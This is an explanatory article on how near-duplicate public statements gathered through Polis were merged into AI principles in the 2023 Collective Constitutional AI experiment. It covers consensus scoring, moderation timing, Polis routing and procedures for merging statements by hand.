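# Merging near-identical public statements into AI principles

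## How public statements become AI principles, and why many are near-identical

Some AI developers have asked members of the public to help write the rules their systems follow. People submit short statements, such as "The AI should tell the truth", and vote on each other's statements. Many submit the same idea in different words. Someone then has to decide which statements to merge, how to word the merged statement, and how many votes support it.

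The best documented case dates from 2023. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into technology, asked about a thousand Americans to help pick rules for a chatbot. Anthropic announced the experiment in a blog post, *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), and Huang, Liao and colleagues published the full method under the same title in 2024.

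### What a constitution does

In this field, a constitution is the full list of principles that a developer trains a model to follow, and each principle is one sentence. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method of training a model with a constitution. A model writes two responses to the same prompt. A model then receives a principle, such as "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive", and picks the response that fits it better. Thousands of these choices become training data, through which the principles shape the finished model's behavior.

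Bai and colleagues used only about ten principles, which they had picked themselves in what they called a "fairly ad hoc and iterative way". They thought a larger set of stakeholders should redo the selection later. The 2023 experiment was an attempt to do roughly that.

In January 2026, Nolan reported in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* that Anthropic was moving from a simple list of principles to a text that explains why the model should act in certain ways. *Claude’s Constitution* is now a long prose description of the values and behaviour the company intends, and is still used in training. So although the 2023 experiment is good evidence about how people merge public statements, it is poor evidence about how Anthropic trains Claude today.

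### How a Polis conversation works

The organisers gathered their statements with Polis, an open-source web application for collecting opinions from large groups. In *Polis*, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) describe how it works. A participant sees one statement at a time, written by another participant or by the organisers, and votes agree, disagree or pass. Participants who think something is missing can submit new statements for others to vote on, but they cannot reply to existing ones. The software shows statements in a semi-random order, favouring those that are new, attract agreement, or help to place people on a map of opinion. Most people vote on only a fraction of the statements.

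The votes form a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An agree vote counts as +1, a disagree vote as −1 and a pass as 0. If a participant never saw a statement, the software fills the gap with that column's average. It then compresses the table to two dimensions, making each participant a point on a map, and finds clusters of points. These clusters are the opinion groups, made up of participants who voted similarly.

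An opinion group in Polis is a cluster of people. Polis does not cluster statements, and the version Small and colleagues describe does no language processing; they note that the same algorithms would work on pictures or audio. So if five people submit the same idea in five wordings, Polis gives it five columns, each with its own voters and score.

The score that mattered in 2023 was group-aware consensus, or GAC. For a statement *s*, it is the product, over all the opinion groups *G*, of the estimated share of each group that agrees:

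$$GAC(s) = \prod_{g \in G} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

Polis estimates the share of each group that agrees with a statement by adding 1 to the group's agree votes, then dividing by the group's total votes on the statement plus 2. The extra 1 and 2 make the estimate one half when nobody in the group has voted. Passes count in the total, so they lower the score.

Suppose 89 of 98 voters in group A and 39 of 48 voters in group B agree with a statement. The estimates are 90/100 = 0.90 for group A and 40/50 = 0.80 for group B, so the GAC is 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72.

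Multiplying the groups' levels of support makes it hard for one large group to give a statement a high score alone. The 2023 conversation split into two opinion groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. With groups of those sizes, a statement that 95% of the larger group and 30% of the smaller support has about 72% support overall, but a GAC of only 0.29. A statement with 72% support in both groups scores 0.52. The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, explains on its page *Group Informed Consensus* that the measure is meant to let a single small group keep a statement from scoring high if the group is united in opposition.

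With overall approval fixed, the GAC score can be higher when groups disagree than when they agree. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two groups, holding 70% and 30% of the voters, and a statement that 60% of all voters approve. If approval is 60% in each group, the product is 0.36. If everyone in the small group approves but only 43% of the large one does, the product is 0.43, the highest possible with 60% overall approval. The paper's main criticism is that the score depends on one particular division of the participants, which may miss other lines of disagreement. In its experiments, the score was also much less robust to missing votes than measures that average over many divisions. The Computational Democracy Project itself warns that the score can vary significantly with the choice of groups. A gap of a few hundredths in GAC between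 two wordings of one idea may therefore reflect little more than which participants saw each wording and how the software divided them into groups.

### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

The organisers recruited 1,002 US adults, aiming for a sample representative by age, gender, income and geography. They admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and talked about it with friends or family. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The blog post and the paper both give an average of 34 votes per person, but 38,252 votes divided by 1,002 people is about 38. The published figure is probably the average number of votes per statement, since dividing by 1,127 does give about 34.

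Moderation removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and off-topic material, leaving 275 statements, which the organisers ranked by GAC. They set the cutoff by matching the number of ideas in the constitution that Anthropic had already written for Claude. They call this the Standard constitution, and they counted 95 distinct ideas in its 58 principles. Two people independently broke the public statements into separate ideas, and the team took statements from the top of the ranking until it also had 95.

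That put the cut-off at a GAC of 0.723. A statement that both groups like equally needs about 85% agreement in each to pass. The invented statement above, with 90% agreement in one group and 80% in the other, would just have missed. The median statement scored 0.70, so fewer than half of the 275 passed. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that no "true" reference point existed for the threshold. They wanted a public list they could compare with the Standard one.

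The team then merged overlapping statements and reworded everything as instructions, mostly beginning "Choose the response that", because the training method uses principles in that form. The resulting public constitution has 75 principles containing 95 ideas, since some principles combine several. One, for example, is to choose the response that is most kind, honest, objective and helpful.

### Where the duplicates come from

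Near-identical statements arise mostly because people don't see what others have already written. In this experiment, participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding one, or on all of them if there were fewer. If a pool has 275 statements, each equally likely to appear, and one already expresses a participant's idea, the participant has an 11% chance (30 in 275) of seeing it within 30 votes. If three statements express the idea, the chance of seeing at least one is still only 29%. These figures are only rough, because the real pool grew over time and Polis does not pick statements evenly. Small and colleagues report from experience that people become more likely to submit what are effectively duplicates as the number of statements grows. Early participants also never see later statements unless they come back.

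People also worry about the same things. Huang and colleagues found little polarisation in the votes, and people who largely agree on what they want from a chatbot will tend to submit similar statements. "The AI should tell the truth", "Ai should not lie" and "The AI should work to help us with information in an honest manner" all passed moderation as separate statements. So did "The AI must be fair and impartial" and "The AI should be fair".

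The organisers opened the conversation with 21 seed statements of their own, because participants in pilots without seeds had been confused and proposed rules that were out of scope. One seed was "The AI should be as helpful to the user as possible". A participant submitted the similar statement "AI should help the human as much as they possibly can". The text doesn't show whether that person was echoing the seed or had the same thought independently.

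Huang and colleagues consider it unlikely that the seeds made a material difference to the final output, since only the first few voters were especially likely to see them. The published lists suggest a somewhat larger role. At least nine of the 21 seeds appear in the public constitution, either alone or merged with participants' versions. Seven of the 21 drew directly on the Standard constitution, and one of those, "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive", appears word for word in both constitutions. Participants voted for it, so its support is real. But some of the roughly 50% overlap that the organisers report between the two constitutions is material they put in themselves. A statement that resembles a seed is therefore weaker evidence of a widely shared concern than one that several people wrote independently.

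### Why the organisers merged

Huang and colleagues gave two reasons for merging near-identical statements, one of which was fairness between ideas. Training draws on the principles in the list, so an idea that appears six times can get more influence than one that appears once. They did not want to give an idea more influence "arbitrarily", merely because some participants had submitted it without seeing that it was already there.

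This argument is only partly persuasive. If an idea appears six times because Polis failed to show people the earlier versions, the repetition is an accident and deserves no extra weight. But six people also cared enough about the idea to write it down, which is information about the public. The statements alone don't show how much of the repetition reflects concern and how much is accidental. The votes don't fully make up for what merging discards, because an agree vote records that a person accepts a rule when it comes up, which is weaker evidence of concern than thinking of it unprompted. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they weighted all statements equally even though some principles probably matter more to people than others.

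The other reason, Anthropic writes, was that the organisers did not know how training would go with a very long and repetitive list. They had 275 statements, compared with 58 principles in a constitution they knew worked. After removing duplicates, they then combined statements that were merely similar, to keep the list close to the Standard constitution in length and density. Anthropic adds that they did not know whether the difference in style mattered.

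Merging near-identical statements seems a reasonable precaution in a first experiment, but it isn't evidence that duplicates do harm. The experiment compared a model trained on the merged public list with one trained on the Standard constitution, so it doesn't show what effect an unmerged public list would have had. The Standard constitution is itself repetitive. Huang and colleagues count the word "harmless" six times in it, and training on it worked well enough for Anthropic to use it in its products.

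Anthropic acknowledges in its post that keeping the duplicates would, in some sense, "have better preserved majority opinions". The team debated the choice and, when it published the post, was still not sure it had made the right trade-off.

In one merge, the organisers combined three statements into a single principle. These were the seed statement "The AI should not say racist or sexist things" and two that participants had added, one against encouraging racism and another against discriminating by race or sexual preference. The statements differ in meaning, since a chatbot could avoid racist language and still treat users differently by sexual preference, which only the last of these rules out. It is also unclear how much support the merged principle has, because each original statement had its own voters and score. The organisers wrote the principle after the voting was over, so participants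 had agreed, at most, to its parts.

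## Removing duplicates before, during or after the vote

Organisers can deal with near-identical statements before, during or after the vote. They can warn people who are about to repeat an existing idea, or clean up the list before voting opens. They can have a moderator reject duplicates as they come in, which is the usual practice on Polis, or keep every wording and merge the duplicates after voting closes.

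When organisers remove duplicates determines which votes they collect. Suppose "The AI should tell the truth" is already in the conversation and someone submits "Ai should not lie". If a moderator rejects the new statement, participants answer the question once and all their votes go to one sentence. But the organisers never learn whether people would have preferred the rejected wording, and they keep the earlier wording only because it came first. If the moderator accepts both, the organisers can compare them, but each gets fewer votes, and someone has to work out later how to combine the two results.

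The main argument for rejecting duplicates early is that votes are scarce. The 2023 votes average about 34 per submitted statement, but up to 139 per statement that passed moderation. With 34 votes, an observed 80% agreement has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, compared with 7 for 139 votes. Group-aware consensus is even more sensitive to small samples, because it requires an estimate for each opinion group. The smaller group would supply about 12 of the 34 votes, and one person in it switching from pass to agree would raise that group's estimate by 7 points.

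People also don't vote much more when there are more statements. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed 119 Polis conversations and found that 10% more statements came with only about 2% more votes per participant. At that rate, doubling the list by adding duplicates would cut the votes per statement by about 43%. The conversations differed in other ways too, so the exact rate may not hold for a new one.

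### What the Polis moderation guide advises

*Moderation*, the Computational Democracy Project's guide for people who run Polis conversations, gives the standard advice, which is to reject duplicates early. If a moderator has accepted "We need better traffic management" and someone then submits "Traffic management has been really bad", the moderator should reject the second. This is meant to make good use of participants' time, since they vote 20 to 60 times on average, while a large conversation can have 1,000 statements or more. If two statements are "subtly different" in meaning, the moderator should accept both.

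The traffic example shows how hard it is to draw that line. One statement is a request for change and the other is a complaint about the past. Someone who thinks traffic management was terrible until last year's reforms would agree with the complaint but not the request. This difference hardly matters to a council that wants to know whether traffic bothers people, but it matters more for AI rules because the wording itself goes into training. For example, a chatbot that refuses to answer a question follows a rule against lying but not a rule to tell the truth.

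The guide also covers statements that contain two ideas. In its example, a participant writes that opioids are a health emergency rather than a matter for the criminal courts, and that doctors who overprescribe should go to prison instead of addicts. The moderator should reject this statement and submit its two ideas as separate seed statements. Otherwise nobody can tell which idea a participant agreed with.

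Merging after the vote often creates this sort of compound statement. The 2023 organisers joined "AI should be easily understandable" and "The ai should give clear and concise answers" into one principle. If a participant had submitted the joined version, a moderator following the guide should have split it. The two practices are partly compatible, because participants had already voted on each half separately, though not on the whole. The organisers also applied the splitting rule loosely during the vote. They accepted "The AI should be kind, honest, and helpful", and one of their own seed statements combined respect for freedom, equality, fair treatment and protection against discrimination.

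When a conversation runs for weeks, new statements eventually become repetitive. The Computational Democracy Project advises closing submissions at that point, with a warning beforehand so that people have time to return and vote on everything. But Gelauff found that only about 8.5% of participants demonstrably came back for a second session, though Polis misses some returns because it tracks people by browser cookie. Closing submissions probably helps newcomers more, because the list of statements they face has stopped growing.

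### What happens to a rejected statement

Polis has two moderation settings. Under strict moderation, the default, participants see a statement only after a moderator accepts it. Under permissive moderation, they see it immediately, and a moderator can remove it later. Of the 115 conversations for which Gelauff could determine the setting, 59 used strict moderation.

Permissive moderation wastes votes on duplicates that a moderator later removes. Gelauff counted 180,944 votes on statements that moderators later rejected for any reason, not only duplication. Polis ignores those votes when it forms opinion groups, though they stay in the exported data. Strict moderation avoids this waste, but people who vote while a statement is in the queue don't see it.

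Polis records an agree vote for each person on the statement they submit, on the assumption that they support it, but this vote is lost when a moderator rejects the statement as a duplicate. Authors aren't told whether a moderator accepted their statement, so they don't know to look for the other version and vote for it. If 20 people submit the same idea and the moderator keeps only the first statement, the other 19 count as supporters only if they happen to see that statement and vote agree.

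A moderator can limit this loss by noting, for each rejected duplicate, which accepted statement it repeats. The export includes the text of rejected statements, marked as such, so the organisers could later use that extra column to count how many people wrote each idea. Gelauff recommends that platforms themselves track the lineage of statements, and reports that doing so changed the opinion groups quite a bit in initial simulations.

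Polis has no edit function, so a moderator who wants to improve a statement's wording has to reject it and submit a replacement, which starts with no votes. Gelauff looked for signs of such replacements and found that 9.8% of the statements organisers added mid-conversation were near-duplicates of a participant's earlier statement, while 0.2% matched a later one. Nearly all of the matches resembled a single earlier statement, and Gelauff found no evidence that organisers were combining sets of statements this way. During a vote, then, moderators seem to deal with duplicates by deleting them, and to combine them only afterwards, if at all.

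### How routing affects late wordings

If a moderator lets two wordings of one idea stay, the later one will usually end with fewer votes. The reason lies partly in how Polis chooses the next statement to show, which its developers call routing. Each statement has a priority:

$$\text{priority} = \left[(1-p)\,(1+E)\,a\,\left(1+8\cdot 2^{-S/5}\right)\right]^2$$

Here *S* is the number of votes so far, and *a* and *p* are the shares of agree and pass votes, estimated with the same added 1 and 2 as in the GAC estimate. *E* is larger for statements that help place people on the opinion map. The chance that a participant sees a given statement next is proportional to its priority.

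The last factor is a bonus for new statements. It starts at 9, falls to 3 after ten votes, and approaches 1 as votes accumulate. A new wording with no votes is about eight times as likely to come up as an established one with the same *E* and 100 votes, of which 85 are agree and 5 are pass. After the new wording receives ten votes, including eight agrees and one pass, it is still between five and six times as likely to come up. After 30 votes at a similar level of support, the two are about equally likely.

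A late wording quickly collects its first 20 or 30 votes and then competes for more on roughly equal terms, but with fewer participants still to come. If 800 of 1,000 people have already left when it appears, it can get about 200 votes at most. Small and colleagues acknowledge that earlier statements end up with more votes despite the bonus for new ones. The number of votes on a wording therefore doesn't show how popular it is. The share of voters who agree is a better measure, but different people will have voted on each version.

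Early passes can do lasting damage to a new statement's priority. If its first five votes are one agree and four passes, its priority is 1/81 of what it would be with five agrees and the same *E*. According to the Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing*, frequent passes suggest unclear phrasing, irrelevance or lack of focus. People may also pass on a duplicate because they have just answered the same question. Gelauff found that rejected statements had a pass rate 6.7 percentage points higher than others in the same conversation with as many votes. This is consistent with people passing on duplicates, but the figure covers statements rejected for any reason, including nonsense.

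Organisers who reanalyse an old conversation need to know when it ran. Because of a bug, Polis gave every statement the same priority between March 2025 and July 2026, so wordings submitted late in a conversation got no extra priority. Polis also lacked this routing in 2015, when Taiwan used it to consult on the regulation of Uber. The developers therefore advised moderators to limit the number of statements more aggressively than they would advise now. Moderators kept 98 of nearly 200 statements, and those they removed included some that repeated what other participants had already said.

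### What the 2023 organisers did

The Collective Constitutional AI team acted against duplicates before, during and after the vote. Huang and colleagues write that requiring participants to cast at least 30 votes before submitting a statement helped to reduce duplicates and nonsense, but they give no figure. The rule must have worked best at the start, when the seed statements were the only ones to vote on and participants had therefore seen the whole list before writing their own.

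A minimum like this also prevents people who leave early from submitting statements. The median participant in Gelauff's data cast 28 votes in a first session, so in an open conversation with a long list, a threshold of 30 would stop more than half of participants from submitting anything on their first visit. The 2023 participants came through a survey company and were told they could finish after 40 votes, so most had a reason to get past 30. An organiser who recruits through social media would probably want a lower threshold.

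The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the statements alone, using criteria that the two organisations had agreed in advance and based partly on the Polis guide. The moderators rewrote statements where they could instead of deleting them. For example, "Never sexually harass" became "The AI should never sexually harass users". Rewriting keeps an idea in the vote, but participants then vote on the moderator's wording.

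Even obvious duplicates, such as "AI should not have bias" and "The AI should be unbiased", got through moderation. A moderator who reads submissions as they arrive can easily forget one from hundreds of statements earlier. When the team merged these duplicates after the vote, it at least had separate votes on each wording.

### Language models and warnings at submission

Language models could take over some of this reading. In an early test, Bhatia and Sukthankar (2024), in *Moderating Democratic Discourse with LLMs*, gave 1,648 statements from five Polis conversations to Mixtral, an open-weight model, and compared its decisions with those of the human moderators. Of the eight configurations they tried, the simplest, which asked only for accept, reject or unsure, did best, with an F1 score of 0.24. (F1 combines the share of the model's rejections that were right with the share of human rejections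 it found, and 1 is perfect.) In the largest conversation, from Bowling Green, Kentucky, the scores imply that the model found about 50 of the 289 human rejections and wrongly rejected about 36 of the 607 acceptable statements.

The test didn't really cover duplicates. Mixtral received each statement on its own, so it couldn't compare it with the others, and none of the labels meant "duplicate". Any statement that the human moderators had rejected as a repeat was therefore likely to count as a miss for the model. Bhatia and Sukthankar explain that detecting duplicates requires giving the model all the other statements too, which often exhausted its memory or exceeded its input limit. They suggest comparing embeddings instead. Today's models can read a thousand short statements at once, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

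Software can also help people avoid submitting duplicates. Small and colleagues proposed in 2021 that Polis show people similar statements as they type, so that they could vote on one of those instead. According to *Machine Learning for Enhancing Deliberation in Online Political Discussions and Participatory Processes* (2025), Polis still relied solely on language-independent methods.

IdeaScale, a commercial platform for collecting ideas, now has such a feature, called the *Idea Duplicate Detection Tool*. While a person types, the software searches existing ideas and displays an alert with the title, author and date of any match. Administrators and moderators also see a similarity percentage and can open an AI-written explanation of why two ideas look alike. IdeaScale says the benefits include fewer duplicates and votes that are less scattered, but it gives no measurements.

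Unlike rejection, a warning shows the author the existing statement and lets them vote for it. But people may settle for something close. Someone about to write "The AI should not lie, even to spare my feelings" might see "The AI should tell the truth", vote for that and leave, and the more specific idea would be lost. The organisers would also not know how many people thought of the idea independently, unless the software saved the abandoned drafts. Small and colleagues wanted more study of how such prompts change what people do.

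### When each timing is the better choice

Rejecting duplicates during the vote makes most sense when there are many statements, few votes, and the organisers mainly want to know which topics matter. Merging afterwards is better when the exact wording matters, as it does for AI principles, provided there are enough votes. If each statement needs about 100 votes, the 38,252 votes of 2023 could have supported about 380 statements. The organisers kept 275, so they could have included about a hundred more wordings. They could have rejected only repeats that differed only in grammar, and decided the doubtful cases after people had voted on both versions.

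Removing duplicates before voting opens suits organisers who can reach the same people twice, once to collect statements and once to hold the vote. Voting on every wording then opens at the same time, and a short list gives most people time to finish it. In the conversations where Gelauff found that participants tended to get through the available statements, the median participant voted on 93% of them, compared with 15% in open-ended conversations. However, people can't add ideas that occur to them while voting. Organisers can combine any of these approaches with a warning at submission that shows people the matching statement. Until someone measures the effect of these warnings, it seems safer to let people submit anyway.

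## Deciding by hand which statements to merge

Once voting has closed, organisers who kept several wordings of an idea have to decide which ones to merge. They can test a pair of statements by trying to write a chatbot response that breaks one but not the other. If nobody can do this in either direction, the two statements require the same behaviour, however different their wording. If somebody can, the response shows a difference that merging might erase.

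### Four relations between statements

The test assigns each pair of statements one of four relations. The examples below come from the 2023 experiment by Huang and colleagues, who listed their merges in an appendix.

| Relation | Example pair | A response that breaks only one | Safe to merge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual entailment | "AI should not have bias" and "The AI should be unbiased" | None | Yes |
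| Containment | "The AI must be fair and impartial" and "The AI should be fair" | One that treats both sides fairly but backs one of them breaks only the first | Only if the difference doesn't matter for the purpose |
| Overlap | "AI should be easily understandable" and "The ai should give clear and concise answers" | A long, simple explanation breaks only the second | Only the part they share |
| Shared topic | "AI should be accessible for people with disabilities" and "The AI should be understanding of people with disabilities" | A condescending remark breaks only the second | No |

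The 2023 team merged all four pairs.

Containment is the most tempting of the unsafe reasons to merge two statements, because one follows from the other. If coders always merged the narrower statement into the broader one, few other statements would be left. "The AI should never be harmful to anyone" covers most of the other safety rules, and "AI should be good oriented" covers almost the whole list. The 2023 team sometimes avoided this, for example by keeping a separate principle on self-harm, although the general rule against harm would have covered it.

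The Collective Intelligence Project ran similar processes with Sri Lankan journalists, Nigerian influencers and former prisoners. It concluded in *Community Models* that people readily agree on "be fair" or "be respectful", but find it much harder to define what that looks like in an AI's behaviour. Merging a specific statement into a broad one loses the detail that is harder to define.

When two statements overlap, the coder should split them first and merge only the part they share. For example, the coder can merge "clear" with "easily understandable" and keep "concise" separate.

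Sorting statements by topic is a good way to find candidates for merging, but a shared topic isn't a reason to merge them. For example, two of the organisers' seed statements were about the balance between the individual and the community, but one put the common good first and the other put individual liberty first. Sorting by topic would group them, even though they contradict each other.

### How the purpose sets the level of detail

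Whether two statements count as one idea also depends on what the list is for. "Do not lie" and "admit uncertainty" are both about honesty, so a single line for both is enough if a company's board wants to know what the public cares about.

For training, "do not lie" and "admit uncertainty" are different. Suppose a user asks when a small local bridge opened, and the model has only a rough idea. One response states the year flatly, and the other gives the same year but adds that it is a guess. "Do not lie" gives the model little guidance in choosing between them, because neither is clearly a lie. Under "admit uncertainty", it should pick the second. A merged principle that said only "be honest" would leave the choice to the model's own idea of honesty.

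Researchers in health and social policy do the same kind of merging in group concept mapping, a method in which participants brainstorm statements and then sort and rate them. The researchers shorten the list before the sorting, usually to a length that suits the sorting and rating. *Stakeholder priorities for rehabilitation to support functioning at home and work* (2026), a study of people on sick leave with back pain, limited the list to 125 statements. *Experiences of everyday racism in Toronto’s health care system* (2021) ended with 35, following advice to stay under 40 so that rating would not tire people. Pantha, Jones and Gray (2025), in *Development of a Reporting Guideline for Trochim’s Concept Mapping*, cut 895 statements to 96, using software that could handle at most 98.

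A pool of public statements doesn't contain a fixed number of ideas that a careful coder could discover. The 2023 team, for example, based its limit of 95 ideas on the length of a constitution that had already worked in training.

Merging statements at the wrong level of detail can mislead even when people check the result. In *Identifying app components that promote physical activity* (2024), a researcher combined "not expensive", "a free app" and "no subscription fees" into "no costs". Three researchers who had attended the sessions compared the merged list with the original statements and approved the final version. But someone who asked for an inexpensive app would accept paying two euros for it, and someone who objected to subscriptions might accept a single payment of twenty, while "no costs" rules out both. The merge is fine for a developer who wants to know whether price matters to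 users, but wrong for one who is deciding how to charge.

In concept mapping, participants rate the statements after the researchers have merged them, so they can at least give a poor rating to a merge that goes too far. The 2023 experiment lacked this safeguard because its participants never voted on the merged wordings.

### What the 2023 merge table contains

Three people merged the statements independently and then settled their differences by consensus. The resulting table has 16 rows, one for each theme, such as "Avoiding harms" or "Lawfulness". Each row lists the original statements, the new wordings, and the numbers of the statements each new wording came from.

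In the table, 72 statements become 34, counting three that a printing error left out. Eight of the 34 are single statements, more or less unchanged, and each of the other 26 combines two or more. All 34 have a recognisable counterpart among the 75 principles of the public constitution. If each of the remaining 41 principles came from one statement, about 113 statements passed the consensus threshold, and merging shortened the list by 38.

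The level of detail varies a good deal between rows. The row on reliability and honesty reduces 13 statements to eight, with separate principles for not lying, admitting flaws, not giving information without confidence in it, and not having definite answers to everything. The row on benefiting humans reduces six statements to two, and combines the common good, peaceful dialogue and flourishing communities in a single principle. Perhaps people who work on AI find it more natural to distinguish kinds of honesty than kinds of social benefit.

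### Keeping one wording

The simplest way to merge is to keep one of the existing statements and drop the others. The team did this for fairness, noting "this subsumes 2", and for helpfulness, keeping the seed statement "The AI should be as helpful to the user as possible". It also merged "The AI should never override the law" into "AI should be law-abiding", which it kept almost word for word.

Keeping one of the original statements has the advantage that participants have voted on its exact wording, but anything found only in the other versions is lost. *Reactions to a Hypothetical Menthol Cigarette Ban among Sexual- and Gender-Minoritized Communities* (2023), a concept mapping study, used this method as a general rule, keeping whichever statement best captured the main idea. The 2023 AI team used it for only three or four of its 26 real merges and wrote a new sentence for the rest.

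### Joining statements with "and"

Most of the new sentences combine the originals, as the one on understandable and concise answers does. The team did the same with the statements about treating everyone equally well and about universal human equality, and with the three on racism, sexism and discrimination.

Joining statements loses little content, which is probably why a team that wanted to avoid editorialising preferred it. But it makes the resulting principle harder to apply. If one response is easier to follow and the other is shorter but denser, a principle that calls for both understandable and concise answers doesn't settle which is better. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left trade-offs between conflicting principles up to the model, and joining statements puts some of those trade-offs inside a single principle.

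Joining different ideas also does not reduce repetition, which was one of the team's reasons for merging. Being understandable and being concise are different ideas, so listing them separately would not have counted either one twice. Joining them only made the list shorter and closer in style to the Standard constitution, whose principles are longer and denser than the public's statements. Pantha and colleagues required each statement to be "singular, specific, and not overlapping", so they would have rejected most of the joined principles.

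### Regrouping several statements at once

In the longest rows, the team sorted a pile of statements into new groups and wrote a principle for each. The row on objectivity starts with ten statements and ends with four principles:

- to be as unbiased and objective as possible on any topic (four statements)
- to encourage users to look at other sources (two statements)
- to give balanced information that reflects all sides (three statements)
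- to stick with facts over opinion (two statements)

The numbers add up to 11 because the team used one statement twice. Its author wanted the AI to stay objective and to encourage users to look at other sources, so the team counted it towards both principles. This is the right way to treat a statement with two ideas, but the team didn't do it consistently. Another participant wrote that the AI should "show concern for all", keep its opinions out and stick with facts. The team put this statement only under facts over opinion and dropped the concern for all.

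The same happened in the reliability row. One participant wanted the AI to provide facts and "all possible solutions to questions", and another wanted "factual, verifiable" information. The merged version says that the AI should only provide facts and should respond as accurately as possible. It doesn't mention solutions or verification. The team may have dropped the request for all possible solutions on purpose, since such an answer would hardly be concise, but the table gives no reasons. A separate principle happens to preserve part of the idea by favouring responses that acknowledge more than one correct answer.

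### Merges that change the meaning

Some merges change a requirement instead of dropping it. One statement said that the AI should "be able to" give objective information on all sides of political disagreements, but the merged version said that it should "always" do so. Someone could easily agree with the first and not the second, for instance because they don't want a survey of opinion every time they ask a simple question. The merge also replaced the references to politics with "all sides of a situation", which would cover even a question about whether the Earth is flat.

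The team merged "AI should only be used as a tool for good", a rule for the people who use AI, into a principle that the AI itself should be oriented towards the good. They also merged "The AI should not wish to eradicate humans", which is about what the AI wants, into a principle about what it does. There is a case for the second change, because a model that compares two responses can only judge what is in them. But responses can express wishes, and the Standard constitution has several principles about the desires that a response implies, so the team could have kept the original meaning.

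The team seems to have put at least one statement in the wrong group. It merged "The ai should not hurt humans" with a statement against encouraging users to harm themselves or others, and the resulting principle forbids only the encouragement. The first statement belonged in the next group, which says that the AI should not cause harm to anyone. Little content was lost, because that principle covers it, but the mistake would matter to someone using the table to work out how many people supported each principle.

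The team lost more content when it reworded the merged statements as instructions for training. One participant wanted the AI to identify itself as an AI "immediately". The merge table keeps that word, but Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* omits it and favours the response that "most identifies" itself as coming from an AI. Another merged statement bans both controlling humans and trying to control them, but the final principle covers only controlling them.

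None of these changes reverses what a participant wrote, and most affect a phrase in a single statement, but nobody voted on them. The team aimed to modify the statements as little as possible. A reader comparing only the final constitution with the raw submissions would still have trouble telling where each phrase went.

### Errors in the published table

The row on diversity contains a clear error. Its merged principle is about accepting people of different races, ages, religions, sexual orientations and economic backgrounds, and it cites statements 1, 2 and 3. But the row prints only two statements, both about asking users for clarification. They belong in the next row, where they also appear. The error is in the original PDF, so the table doesn't show whether participants named those five characteristics or the team assembled them. The team published its data, so readers can search the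 submissions for likely sources.

The reliability row's reference to statement 13 is correct, because the PDF lists 13 statements. It looks like a second error in at least one automatic conversion of the paper to text, which drops "The AI should be honest" and leaves only 12.

The row on helpfulness seems to have a wrong number. It credits the merged wording to statement 1, which a participant wrote, but the wording is from statement 2, the organisers' seed. The slip is small, but it hides the fact that a seed replaced a participant's sentence.

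### Whether selection or merging came first

The team's two accounts differ on the order of the steps. In the paper, Huang and colleagues describe selecting statements by consensus score, then merging those that passed. In the earlier blog post, Anthropic describes removing duplicates from all 275 statements and then combining similar ideas, but doesn't say when it applied the consensus threshold. The policy memo of December 2023 says only that the submissions were "consolidated".

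Whether the team selects or merges statements first affects which ideas get in. With about 139 votes per statement, the sampling error in a consensus score is roughly 0.05. If an idea's true score is 0.70, just below the threshold of 0.723, a single wording has about a one in three chance of passing. If participants submitted three wordings with the same true score, the chance that at least one passes is about 70%. Selecting first therefore favours ideas that many people submitted, even if the team merges the duplicates afterwards.

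The merge table suggests that the paper has the order right. One seed statement said that the AI should be careful to balance both sides on controversial political issues. A participant's statement in the objectivity row is almost the same, calling for "balanced information that reflects both sides of the political spectrum". Yet the seed is in neither the merge table nor the final constitution. If the team had merged across all 275 statements, it would surely have merged these two. More likely, the team had already set the seed aside because it fell below the threshold. The table also doesn't look like the record of a second pass alone, because it includes duplicates as obvious as the two statements on bias.

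The two accounts may not conflict. To count 95 distinct ideas, the team had to recognise repeated ideas before it set the cutoff, even if it only rewrote the statements later. It is unclear from the published descriptions whether anyone removed a statement as a duplicate before the ranking. The team also released the code it used to create the constitution. Someone could use the data to list every statement that scored at least 0.723 and look for any that are missing from both the merge table and the constitution.

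### A procedure for merging by hand

The coders should start with written rules that cover the list's purpose, its level of detail, and what to do with each relation between statements. For AI principles, a sensible default is to merge statements that entail each other, to keep both when one contains the other, and never to merge statements only because they share a topic. If the resulting list is too long, dropping whole statements by a published threshold is better than squeezing several into one sentence. The 2023 team set moderation criteria in advance, but Huang and colleagues report no written rules for merging.

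Before merging anything, the coders should split statements that contain more than one idea. *Mixed‐Methods Study Identifying Key Intervention Targets to Improve Participation* (2018), a concept mapping study with patients who have an autoimmune disease, split such statements first, then gave each piece a keyword, grouped the pieces by keyword, and went through one group at a time. The 2023 team also broke statements into separate ideas, but reported doing so only to count them. If it had merged the pieces, "concern for all" would not have fit any group, and someone would have had to decide what to do with it.

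At least two people should then merge the statements independently. They should not see the votes, because a coder who knows that a statement barely passed may be too willing to merge it with a more popular one. Huang and colleagues do not say whether their coders could see the scores. Four of the paper's authors carried out this stage together, so the three coders were presumably among them. Colleagues on one project are likely to share assumptions about which differences matter, so it would help to include an outsider.

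The coders should measure their agreement before they discuss anything. The simple percentage is misleading here, because most pairs of statements obviously don't belong together. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two coders, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of statement pairs on which the coders agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each merged as many pairs as before but chose them at random. The roughly 113 statements from 2023 form 6,328 pairs, of which the published table merges 53. Suppose two coders each merge 50 pairs but have only 25 in common. They agree on 99.2% of all pairs, but kappa is only 0.50. With three coders, the organisers can calculate kappa for each pair of coders and average the results.

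A low kappa usually means that the rules are too vague, and the coders should revise them and try again. A high kappa shows that the coders applied the rules in the same way, but not that the participants would have accepted the merges. The 2023 team reported no agreement statistic and did not publish the three coders' separate versions, so readers can't tell how many merges the coders disagreed on.

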